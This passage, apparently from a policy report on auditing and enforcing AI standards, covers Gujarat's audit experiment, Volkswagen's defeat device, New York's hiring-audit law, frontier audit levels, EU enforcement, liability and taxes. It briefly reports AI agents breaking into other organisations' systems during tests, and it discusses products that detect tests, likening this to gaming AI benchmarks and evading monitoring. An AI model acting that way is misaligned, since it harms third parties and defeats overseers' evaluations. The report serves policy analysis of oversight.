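Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from better auditors.

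The researchers also measured pollution again six months after the last audits and found that it was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. They argue, plausibly, that the parts depend on each other. Without rechecks, randomly assigned auditors could still take bribes, and if customers chose their auditors, a lenient one could still attract business despite the rechecks. Even with only one reading in five rechecked, an audit team that falsified many reports would probably have at least one of them rechecked. If it falsified 15, the most it could file in a year, and each had a 20% chance of a recheck, the chance of at least one recheck would be 1 −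 0.8¹⁵, or about 96%.

The experiment is strong evidence that company-paid audits can fail despite rotation and accreditation, and that a different arrangement can fix much of the problem. It is weaker evidence that honest audits of AI would reduce harm, because Gujarat's regulator already punished violations. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the utilities of about 10% of the plants. Honest reports may change nothing if the authority receiving them doesn't act. An engineer can also recheck a chimney ten days later, whereas someone rechecking a hiring tool would need the same version of the tool and the same applicants' data.

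### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Even an honest tester can get a false result if the product can detect that it is being tested. In a laboratory emissions test, a car runs on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds, and nobody turns the steering wheel. Volkswagen's software used signs like these to detect a test and turned the emission controls fully on while it lasted, but turned them down on the road.

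In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University used portable equipment to measure emissions from three diesel cars on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Passat 5 to 20 times. Both had passed when tested on rollers in a laboratory. The International Council on Clean Transportation, which commissioned the work, had expected to show that diesel cars in the US were clean and wasn't looking for fraud.

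After the results came out in 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled nearly 500,000 cars. California's regulator tested the cars again and found that emissions were still too high. Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that it had installed the software, after regulators refused to approve its next models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

The harm was almost a pure externality. Buyers got cars that drove well, and the people who breathed the fumes couldn't trace them to a brand, so monitoring customer complaints would have found nothing. Repeating the laboratory test more carefully would not have helped either. Measuring the same pollutant in a setting the software didn't recognise exposed the cheating.

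Vadlamani and colleagues cite the case as a warning about AI benchmarks. They also mention a 1990s dispute in which the software company Pendragon accused Sun Microsystems of tuning its software to a well-known speed test. The chatbot equivalent of testing a car on the road is to score a sample of real conversations by the same rules as the test and compare the results. A large gap would show that the test score was a poor guide to the product in use, but it wouldn't prove cheating, since real users ask different questions.

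### New York's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Since July 2023, employers that use such software have had to pay an independent auditor to calculate impact ratios by sex and race every year. Employers must also publish the results and tell applicants about the tool. The fine for a violation is $500 to $1,500 a day.

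For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acting as job seekers searched for these documents at 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a similarly low count of 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer decides for itself whether this applies, so if two companies use the same software, only the one that says it gives the score the most weight may need an audit. An outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, has decided that the law doesn't apply, or is ignoring it. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this situation.

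Employers also had a reason not to publish their audits. A violation every day for a year would cost at most $547,500, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant bring a much more expensive discrimination case. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with bad results may have kept them private. New York had no rechecks like those in Gujarat, which could distinguish between such explanations.

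The auditors' task was also vague. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules don't specify how an auditor gets access to the software, what evidence to collect, how to interpret it, or whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. Most employers rent the software, so they and their auditors usually can't see how it works or what data the vendor trained it on.

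In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law up to June of that year. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city agency in charge found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. Because all 32 had published audits, the review couldn't measure how many other companies should have done so but hadn't.

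The Comptroller's staff also called the city's hotline with test complaints about hiring software, and 75% of the calls never reached the agency. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that one caller was told to complain to the employer. The city had relied mainly on complaints to find violations and had received very few, perhaps partly because callers were not getting through to the agency.

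The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to do more. It accepted 10 of 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding violations without them, or fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. According to *Null Compliance*, part of the problem is that the law gives the agency no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller concluded that the law does allow such investigations and that the agency rarely conducted them. If the Comptroller is right, the city could fix much of the enforcement problem without a new law, but employers would still decide for themselves whether they need an audit.

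### Levels of assurance for frontier developers

A reader of an audit report needs to know how hard the auditor looked. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels of assurance for developers of "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best:

| Level | Length | Main access | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
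| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to the model, selected documents | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Samples of logs, records of past incidents, interviews, some model internals | Problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | All models, decisions and relevant internal messages | Tampering with the monitoring equipment | Several million dollars a year |
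| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections | Unknown methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1 the auditor accepts most of what the company says without verifying it, so a typical conclusion is that a three-week evaluation found no evidence of a particular danger. At level 2 the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and checks that the model it is auditing is the one the public uses. This would have caught a simple version of Volkswagen's trick. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 they considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible.

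They want audits to cover the whole company because a correct finding about one product can mislead. An auditor might clear the main chatbot while a version for one large customer runs with weaker filters. The company might also relax a filter a week after the audit. Findings should therefore lapse when the conditions behind them change. The auditor would review matters that change slowly, such as management, once or twice a year, check again after a major release or incident, and use software to monitor what changes daily.

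The weak point of the proposal by Brundage and colleagues is that companies may pay their own auditors below level 3. At level 2, the proposal relies on accreditation, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and limits on how much an auditor depends on one client. These measures resemble those that failed in Gujarat. The proposal also includes a body that would audit the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. This is closer to what worked in Gujarat, provided that the body repeats some of the auditors' tests instead of reading their paperwork. Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that assess AI models, so they have an interest in a larger market for audits.

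The scheme covers social harms such as addiction to AI, but its example methods mostly concern dangerous abilities, security and concealment. An auditor who finds that a model can't help with cyberattacks still doesn't know whether its users are losing skills. Most vendors of CV tools would also be unable to afford the audits.

### A prototype for ordinary systems

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes an assessment that could suit smaller systems. The assessor identifies who leads, designs, builds, installs and uses the system, and whom it affects, then interviews these people and collects data, code and documents. A grid describes four levels of practice, from "lagging" to "industry-leading", for each stage from the original idea to monitoring after release.

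The grid rates the process and the outcome separately because a team may think carefully about how a tool will fit into people's work and still build one that doesn't fit. The ratings lead to one of four overall grades. One of these is "inadequate access", so a company can't pass by withholding the records an assessor would need to find fault.

Kim and colleagues tried the method on two tools. They conducted four interviews about a private firm's tool for labelling business documents and seven about a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They also gave six experts a ten-minute presentation and asked for their opinions. The results were encouraging, but the researchers describe them as exploratory. Because they applied the method themselves and revised it as they went, the trials don't show that two independent assessors would give the same grade.

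The trials are also weak evidence about societal harm. Neither covered a system in live use, because the firm had already withdrawn the labelling tool and the agency was still testing the housing tool. The method calls for interviews with the people a system affects, but the housing trial included only people who ran, built or used the tool, with no one representing housing applicants. The researchers acknowledge that a proper test would randomly assign organisations to this method or another and track over several years whose systems improved.

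### Auditing a system in live use

Vadlamani and colleagues propose treating the audit of a live system as a statistical problem. The auditor specifies a constraint, such as an impact ratio of at least 0.8, and updates the estimated probability that the system is violating it as new data arrive, instead of issuing a dated certificate. This suits gradual harm well, but the approach is still research and has not been tested as an auditing service.

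One obstacle is that auditors can't observe some outcomes. A hiring tool's auditor can count the people it rejected but will never learn how well they would have done the job. Another obstacle is that the verdict depends on which fairness constraint the auditor tests. In the US, the news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, of wrongly labelling too many Black defendants as high-risk. Its developer replied that a given score meant the same risk for Black and white defendants.

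Two audits can disagree about whether a program treats two groups equally, and both can be right. Suppose a program predicts who will reoffend, and 500 of 1,000 people in one group reoffend, compared with 200 of 1,000 in another. The program flags 600 people in the first group and 200 in the second, and in each group 60% of those it flags reoffend. It wrongly flags 240 of the 500 people in the first group who don't reoffend (48%), but only 80 of the 800 in the second (10%). More data wouldn't settle which measure the auditor should use, so the standard has to specify it.

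### Checking the monitoring itself

A product test shows how a system behaved during the test. Checking the company's monitoring shows how likely the company is to notice later changes in that behaviour, which matters a great deal if it updates the product every few weeks.

An auditor can check compliance by sampling the logs. Suppose a chatbot company says that its staff properly follow up every conversation its classifier flags. An auditor picks 300 flagged conversations at random and finds no mistakes. If staff had mishandled 1% of them, the auditor would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake, so the true rate is probably below 1%. The auditor has to choose the sample, because the company could pick 300 conversations that it knows were handled well. Ruling out a rarer failure rate of 0.01% in the same way would take about 30,000 conversations.

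Logs also can't show what the monitoring failed to record. An auditor can look for these gaps by planting test cases. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical argument by the economist David Rahman for secretly changing something to see whether the person paid to watch it reports the change. With a CV tool, the auditor could feed invented records, in which the impact ratio falls by 0.01 a month, into a copy of the monitoring system and see when the alarm goes off. Using a copy avoids harming real applicants.

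To test a chatbot company's monitoring, the auditor could insert 100 invented conversations that show signs of delusion. If the company's system flags 90 of them, its detection rate for such cases is probably between 83% and 94%. This works only if the invented conversations resemble real ones. If the company can recognise them, it can treat them differently, just as Volkswagen's software lowered emissions when it detected that a car was on test rollers. The Comptroller's calls to New York's hotline were also planted cases, and they cost little more than staff time.

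The auditor can also compare the company's internal list of faults with complaints, news stories and researchers' findings. If outsiders reported 40 faults in a year and the company had already recorded 30 of them, its monitoring caught 75% of the faults that outsiders noticed. If the company repaired only five of those 30, the problem is its management rather than its monitoring.

A company could add entries to its fault list after the news broke, so the auditor needs proof of when it made each one. Brundage and colleagues include tamper-evident logs across a company's systems only at level 4, but a vendor could simply send the auditor a copy of its fault list every month. An authority inspecting a CV vendor could do much of this checking without seeing inside the model. Under the AI Act, however, the vendor checks its own monitoring before the tool goes on sale.

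## What makes companies comply, and would liability or taxes work better?

Even an honest audit changes nothing if a bad result costs the company nothing. The economist Gary Becker gave the standard account of how large the cost has to be in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A company that cares only about money will comply if

p × F > S

where p is the chance that an authority catches and punishes a violation, F is the penalty, and S is what the company saves by not complying.

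The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover for most violations. If the chance of detection is 5%, the expected fine is at most 0.15% of turnover, or €1.5 million a year for a company with a turnover of €1 billion. If proper monitoring would cost that company €2 million a year, it saves money by skipping it. Doubling either the fine or the chance of detection would raise the maximum expected fine to €3 million, which is more than the cost of monitoring.

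Nobody knows the detection rate for AI violations, but 5% isn't obviously too low. New York City's agency found one problem in a set of hiring audits. The state Comptroller found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits, which suggests the agency detected about 6%.

The formula also helps set the size of a fine. The safeguard that costs a firm 3 per copy spares outsiders harm worth 5. With a 5% chance of detection, the firm will install it only if the fine exceeds 3 / 0.05 = 60 per copy. Economists usually recommend dividing the harm by the chance of detection, which gives a fine of 5 / 0.05 = 100. The firm's expected fine then equals the harm, so it will install a safeguard that costs 3 or 4 but not one that costs 6, which would cost more than the harm it prevents. But someone has to estimate the harm, and a small firm may not have 100 per copy to pay.

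Penalties do change companies' behaviour, though companies don't follow this formula exactly, since managers also worry about their reputation and many obey the law without calculating anything. In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005), Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward studied water pollution from US pulp and paper mills. They found that one additional fine cut violations across the whole state by about two-thirds in the following year, mostly because mills that had not been fined also became more careful. If AI companies react in the same way, the first few fines will matter far more as a deterrent than for the money they raise. However, regulators could see most of the mills' violations because the mills had to report their discharges every month, and makers of hiring tools won't have to report such figures to anyone.

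### Fines and orders

These are the highest fines under the two main EU laws:

| Violation | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| AI Act, banned practice | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| AI Act, most duties for high-risk systems and general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% |
| AI Act, misleading information to a national authority | €7.5 million or 1% |
| Digital Services Act | 6% |

Where the AI Act gives two figures for a maximum fine, the higher one usually applies. For small companies, the lower one applies to fines that national authorities impose. A small vendor of CV-screening tools with a turnover of €10 million therefore faces a fine of at most €300,000 for breaking the high-risk rules. If the chance of receiving that maximum fine is 5%, the expected fine is €15,000.

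An order to take the product off the market can hurt such a vendor much more than a fine. Three months without sales would cost it €2.5 million in revenue, over eight times the maximum fine. An order also stops the harm, whereas a company can pay a fine and carry on while the authority lets it. But an authority will hesitate to withdraw a product that thousands of businesses rely on, and the companies that make such products know this.

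National authorities will enforce the rules on high-risk systems, and many are not ready. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which office would be their single point of contact. By March 2026 only eight had done so, according to 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

### What the EU has enforced so far

The Commission itself enforces the rules on general-purpose models, a power it gained on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order changes, restrict a model's access to the market and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when these powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

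Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* explains that the first formal requests for information went out on 24 August. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission asked developers of the most advanced models how they keep people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. A company that doesn't answer gets a second request and can then be fined just for not answering.

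OpenAI and Anthropic received requests about incidents in which their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only the requests.

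These cases may depend on whether the Act, which exempts research, covers accidents during testing. Some lawyers doubt that it does. Others argue that the incidents reveal a failure to assess risks, which the law requires. If the doubters are right, the Commission may be unable to punish the most serious incidents of 2026, whatever it finds.

After four months, the AI Office had asked questions but imposed no known fine on a model's maker. That isn't surprising, since companies need time to reply and a case has to survive in court. Still, Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports criticism of the pace of enforcement and the resources behind it. Uuk also describes an open letter in which three civil society groups point out that the strictest duties rest on companies' own declarations. The groups urge the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, in effect asking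 for a higher probability of detection (Becker's p).

The AI Office has opened some new channels for reporting violations. Anyone can file a complaint, employees can report their company confidentially, and businesses that build on someone else's model can report missing documentation. These businesses may be the most useful source, because they have technical knowledge and a commercial reason to complain.

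The Digital Services Act is older and has led to fines. In July 2026 the Commission fined the online marketplace AliExpress €550 million, the largest fine under that law so far, according to ABC News' *EU hits AliExpress with record 550M-euro fine over unsafe and counterfeit goods* (2026). It had fined Temu, another marketplace, €200 million a few months earlier, and X €120 million in December 2025.

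The AliExpress case matters for process standards because the company was fined for failing to assess and reduce systemic risks properly. The Commission did not have to prove that a specific toy had injured a child. AliExpress called the fine disproportionate and said it had invested heavily in risk assessment, so a court may have to decide how good an assessment has to be. The case was also slow, with the fine coming 13 months after the Commission published its preliminary findings in June 2025.

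Penalties sometimes lead to changes. The EU accepted X's proposed corrective measures in July 2026, seven months after its fine (Boursorama, 2026, *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025*). In November it told TikTok to change its video feed because of a "rabbit hole effect" (Euronews, 2026, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*). The TikTok case is a closer precedent for chatbots than counterfeit goods are, because it targets the design of a product that may cause harm gradually.

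An AI case under the same law is still open. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X used its chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs, and at least 23,000 of the resulting images were child sexual abuse material. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, argues that the existing duty to assess systemic risks should have helped prevent this, and asks whether Europe needs new rules or better enforcement of existing ones. The EU has now added a new rule, a ban on AI systems that produce such images. The ban began to apply in December 2026, as the European Commission announced, and carries the 7% fine. It makes a violation easier to prove, because the authority no longer has to argue about the quality of a risk assessment, but it covers only one kind of harm.

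### Buyers, insurers and certifiers

A customer can enforce a standard without this delay. Suppose a city invites bids for a CV-screening tool and requires each vendor to submit its impact ratio for every type of job. A vendor that can't produce the figures loses the sale, so the chance of detection is close to 100%. The Commission publishes model contract clauses that public bodies can use to impose such requirements on AI suppliers.

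Public purchasing can also influence private buyers. In *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (2014), Timothy Simcoe and Michael Toffel found that when Californian cities required green certification for their own buildings, private developers there adopted the same certification more often, partly because local architects and builders had learned how to meet it. Something similar could happen with hiring software, because a vendor that has calculated its impact ratios for a city can easily show them to a private buyer such as a bank. But a public buyer can enforce a standard only on companies that want its business, and it may care more about price than about rejected applicants.

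Insurance can turn a distant risk into a yearly bill. If a vendor has a 2% chance each year of having to pay €5 million in damages, a fair premium is €100,000. If a fairness test halves the risk, the premium drops to €50,000. The vendor then has a reason to run the test now, and the insurer has a reason to check that it did.

An insurer charges only for losses its customer might have to pay, though. If the law never makes a chatbot company pay for users' loneliness, that harm won't affect the premium. Insurers may also refuse to cover the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (Abraham and Schwarcz, 2022) argues that insurers often do much less to make their customers safer than the theory suggests, because adjusting the premium is cheaper than inspecting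 a business.

Losing a certificate can be worse than a fine if the company can't sell without it, as when its product needs approval from a notified body. The maker of a CV tool assesses itself, so it has no certificate to lose unless its customers demand one. A certifier that depends on its clients' fees may also be lenient, as the auditors in Gujarat were.

### Shavell's four factors

Instead of setting rules in advance, a government can let injured people sue. If the firm in the earlier example always had to pay for the 5 in harm, it would spend 3 to avoid it, and no official would need to know that the safeguard existed. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell identified four factors that determine which approach works better:

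| Factor | Regulation is better if | Gradual, widely spread AI harm |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The regulator understands the risk at least as well as the firm | Mostly favours liability, because the firm knows its own system |
| Ability to pay | The harm could exceed the firm's assets | Favours regulation for small firms and very large harms |
| Chance of escaping a lawsuit | Victims can't find the cause, or each lose too little to sue | Strongly favours regulation |
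| Administrative cost | Rules are cheap to apply compared with lawsuits | Favours liability if few systems do harm, regulation if many do |

The third factor is decisive for most of these harms. In the example, the firm installs the safeguard only if it expects to pay for at least 60% of the harm, because 0.6 × 5 = 3. If a million people each lose €20 and a lawsuit costs €5,000, nobody sues alone, and the firm pays nothing for €20 million of harm. A class action, in which many victims sue together, can solve this if they know what harmed them.

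Often they can't prove it even then. In the earlier example, a chatbot adds two million cases of compulsive use to the ten million that would have happened anyway, so the chance that it caused any given case is only one in six. Civil courts generally require a claimant to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. With only this evidence, all twelve million people would lose, and the company would pay nothing for two million injuries. Statistics alone could meet that test only if the chatbot more than doubled the risk. Courts could instead award each person a sixth of their loss, which would give the company the right incentive, but they have accepted this approach only in a few areas, such as some drug and asbestos cases.

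A regulator doesn't need to identify individual victims. A trial comparing users with and without a feature could show that the feature caused the extra cases, and the regulator could then order a change.

The knowledge factor is unclear. A vendor knows its model better than an official does, but neither may know what five years of chatbot use does to people, and only a regulator can combine data from competing companies. Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funded, add that companies further down the supply chain may lack both knowledge and control. Negligence law generally asks whether a defendant could have foreseen the harm, and an AI agent that chooses its own methods may do things that nobody foresaw. Reed and colleagues propose dividing responsibility according to what each company knew, controlled and could have prevented. That seems fair, but a victim would face several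 defendants who could blame one another.

### Europe's new product liability law

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive avoids some of these problems. It covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026 and, unlike the 1985 law it replaces, expressly includes software and AI systems. A claimant must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the company was careless. Bystanders can claim as well as buyers, so the directive can remedy some true externalities.

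Two provisions help claimants who can't inspect an AI system. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is at least likely. A company also remains responsible for defects caused by its own updates, or by a failure to supply safety updates, while it controls the product.

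But the directive compensates only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and loss of private data. A patient injured by a faulty diagnostic program can claim, and perhaps so can someone who develops a psychiatric illness after months of using a chatbot. The rejected job applicant can't, because the directive doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial losses, and has to rely on national equality law instead. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made evidence easier to obtain in such cases, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

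### Lawsuits in the United States

American courts are already hearing claims about gradual and hidden AI harm. Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has strong protections for young users and wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules. It also faces more than a dozen private suits.

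A state is better placed to sue than most victims are. It can represent many people at once, it has lawyers and investigators, and it can claim that a company misled the public without proving what caused each person's illness. But a claim of deception fits harm to users best. A company that described its product's dangers honestly would have a good defense, even if the product also harmed people who had never read the description.

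A lawsuit against Workday is testing whether a company that makes hiring software can be liable for discrimination. Derek Mobley, who is over 40, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and received only rejections, including one at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed a discrimination claim against Workday to proceed, on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 the judge gave preliminary approval for other applicants over 40 to join the age claim. If the theory holds, Workday may have to pay for a loss that nobody had recorded in their accounts. But the case began more than two years before that approval, and it exists because one applicant noticed a pattern and suspected software.

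### Taxing the harm

A tax doesn't depend on anyone suing, or on an official knowing which safeguard is best. If the firm in the example had to pay a tax of 5 on each copy without the safeguard, it would spend 3 on the safeguard to avoid the tax. But the tax has to depend on the harm. A tax of 5 on every copy, with or without the safeguard, would raise money and reduce sales, but it would give firms no reason to install the safeguard.

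Faivre and Cen give three reasons to tax AI: to discourage harmful activity, to compensate the people it harms, and to pay for oversight. They also see practical advantages, since companies already file tax returns, governments already audit them, and the US Congress can pass a tax with a simple majority when other laws would need 60 votes in the Senate. Several American politicians have proposed taxes. Senator Bernie Sanders, for example, wants a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in shares, to start a public wealth fund. Virginia has approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use.

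Only some of these would reduce an externality. A one-time tax on shares redistributes wealth, but it costs a company the same whether its products are safe or dangerous. A tax on electricity gives the company a reason to use less. Suppose a chatbot causes 150 tonnes of emissions a day, as in the earlier example of a billion prompts, and each tonne is taxed at €80. The company would owe €12,000 a day, or about €4.4 million a year, so it would gain by spending up to €2.2 million a year to halve its emissions. That bill may seem small for a large company, because the estimated harm per prompt is also small. In the EU, power stations already pay for their emissions, so a second tax on the same tonnes would need another justification.

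Faivre and Cen concede that even electricity is hard to tax precisely, because data centres do other computing besides AI. A search engine's results may later help to train a model, and it isn't obvious whether the electricity used to produce them should be taxed. Lawmakers also have to choose between taxing the developer, the company that uses the model and the owner of the data centre. A tax on electricity use encourages efficiency, while a tax on reserved capacity encourages predictable demand, which may matter more to households whose bills rise because a utility has built too much. A company can also move its computing to a place with lower taxes, which would ease the strain on one town's water supply but wouldn't help the climate.

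They doubt that a tax suits discrimination or loss of privacy at all. To tax a CV tool for each unfair rejection, the tax office would have to count unfair rejections, and the difficulty of doing so also makes regulation hard. The tax would also in effect sell permission to discriminate, and most legal systems don't let a company pay to treat people unequally.

A tax sets the price of a harm but not its amount. Martin Weitzman showed in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) that, when the regulator is unsure what reductions will cost, a limit works better than a tax if each extra unit of harm does much more damage than the one before. A dry town's water supply is an example, because the last few million litres matter far more than the first. Carbon emissions are closer to the opposite case, because each tonne does about as much damage as the one before.

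### Do the rules cost more than they are worth?

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendment postponed this problem without solving it. The Commission published a cost estimate with its 2021 proposal for the Act. For an average high-risk system, worth about €170,000, meeting the requirements would cost the provider €6,000–7,000 and verification another €3,000–7,500, together between 5% and 9% of the system's value. The deployer would spend €5,000–8,000 a year on human oversight.

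These figures leave out the largest cost for some companies. The study behind the proposal, led by the think tank CEPS, estimated that a company without a quality management system would pay €193,000–330,000 to set one up and €71,400 a year to maintain it. Averaged over five years, the total is €110,000–137,000 a year, which is a little over 1% of turnover for a vendor with sales of €10 million but more than 10% for one with sales of €1 million. The objection is therefore strongest for small companies, and rules that only large ones can afford may reduce competition.

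The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposes much technology regulation, used the study in 2021 to predict that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years. Researchers who had worked on the study replied that this prediction treated the worst case as typical. Many providers already have a quality management system or test their products, and most AI systems are not high-risk. The reply is convincing about the €31 billion figure, but all these estimates predate the final law and its standards, so none measures what companies will pay.

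The benefits are even less certain. For example, the CV tool wrongly screens out 160 people a year. If a new quality management system costs its maker €110,000–137,000 a year and prevents all of these errors, each one costs about €700–860 to prevent. If it prevents half of them, the cost per error doubles. An interview that gives someone a one-in-ten chance of a job worth an extra €10,000 to them is worth €1,000, so the benefit would exceed the cost in the first case but not in the second. The calculation is crude, because someone else usually gets the interview instead, and much of the harm is the unfairness, which has no market price. But it shows that a rule can be worthwhile for a tool that handles 20,000 applications a year and wasteful for one that handles 200.

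The costs also affect who will comply. A vendor with sales of €10 million saves €71,400 a year by not maintaining the system and risks a fine of €300,000. If it considers only money, it will comply only when the chance of a fine is above 24%. If the authority would also take the tool off the market for three months, the vendor risks €2.8 million in fines and lost revenue, and a chance of about 2.6% is enough to make it comply.

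### Using several instruments together

Shavell concluded that regulation and liability often work best together. A regulator sets a minimum standard for everyone, low enough to be reasonable for ordinary firms, and the threat of a lawsuit gives firms with unusually dangerous products a reason to do more. This works only if meeting the standard isn't a complete defence in court, because otherwise no firm would gain by exceeding it.

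Courts have long treated standards as evidence but haven't let them decide a case on their own. In *T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held a tugboat owner liable for barges lost in a storm because his two tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Hardly any other tug owners supplied radios either, but the court decided that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a cheap precaution.

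The new European directive gives safety rules more weight than that. A court presumes that a product was defective if it broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. A provider of a high-risk medical program that ignored its monitoring duties would therefore risk losing lawsuits as well as paying a fine. The court can order the provider to disclose its monitoring records, which could then become evidence. Departing from a harmonised standard wouldn't trigger the presumption by itself, because those standards are voluntary.

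Companies may measure less if they expect to have to disclose the results. Under a Texas law in force since January 2026, a company has a defence if it finds its own violation through an internal review and substantially follows NIST's framework or a similar one. This gives companies a reason to look for problems, although it might also protect a company whose review was superficial.

Taxes can support the other instruments by paying for inspectors. A 0.01% levy on the sales of AI companies with combined sales of €100 billion a year would raise €10 million a year, enough for about 100 inspectors at €100,000 each. If the inspectors raised the chance of detection from 5% to 10%, the expected cost of breaking the rules would double even if fines stayed the same.

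## Who decides which societal values a standard protects?

Inspectors and fines can make companies follow a standard even if it is a bad one. If a standard for hiring tools contains the wrong test of fairness, strict enforcement spreads the mistake to more companies. People also disagree about which test is wrong.

### Two tests of fairness

Suppose a hiring tool assesses 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. In the first group 500 people could do the job well, and in the second 300 could. The tool recommends 80% of the suitable people and 10% of the unsuitable ones in both groups, so its error rates are equal. But it recommends 450 people from the first group and only 310 from the second, an impact ratio of 0.69. To equalise the selection rates, the vendor could lower the bar for the second group:

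| | First group | Second group, same bar | Second group, lower bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended | 450 | 310 | 450 |
| Share of suitable people recommended | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Share of unsuitable people recommended | 10% | 10% | 26% |

With the same bar, the tool passes a clause that requires equal error rates and fails one that requires an impact ratio of 0.8. With the lower bar, it does the reverse. Better engineering won't remove the conflict. If q₁ and q₂ are the shares of suitable people in the two groups, and the tool recommends a share t of suitable people and f of unsuitable ones in both, the gap between the selection rates is

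(q₁ − q₂) × (t − f)

The gap here is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, or 14 percentage points. It would be zero only if both groups contained the same share of suitable people or the tool couldn't distinguish suitable people from unsuitable ones.

Someone who thinks the employer should take applicants as they are will prefer equal error rates, while someone who thinks the second group had worse schools and employers should help make up for it will prefer equal selection rates. If the vendor judges suitability by past managers' ratings and those managers were prejudiced, the figure of 300 is too low, and equal error rates will hide the prejudice.

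A committee can reduce the conflict by allowing tolerances. If it lets error rates differ by 5 percentage points, the tool can recommend 85% of the suitable people and 15% of the unsuitable ones in the second group. That makes 360 people, just enough for a ratio of 0.8. But setting the tolerances requires a value judgment about how much unequal treatment of each kind is acceptable.

Other technical terms hide similar choices. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023) asks whether the "representativeness" of a dataset is a mathematical property, a legal issue or a moral question. Standards committees can't contradict the law, so it settles some of these choices in advance. Within those limits, committees have considerable discretion over measures against discrimination, according to *It's complicated* (2025).

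### How a European standard gets adopted

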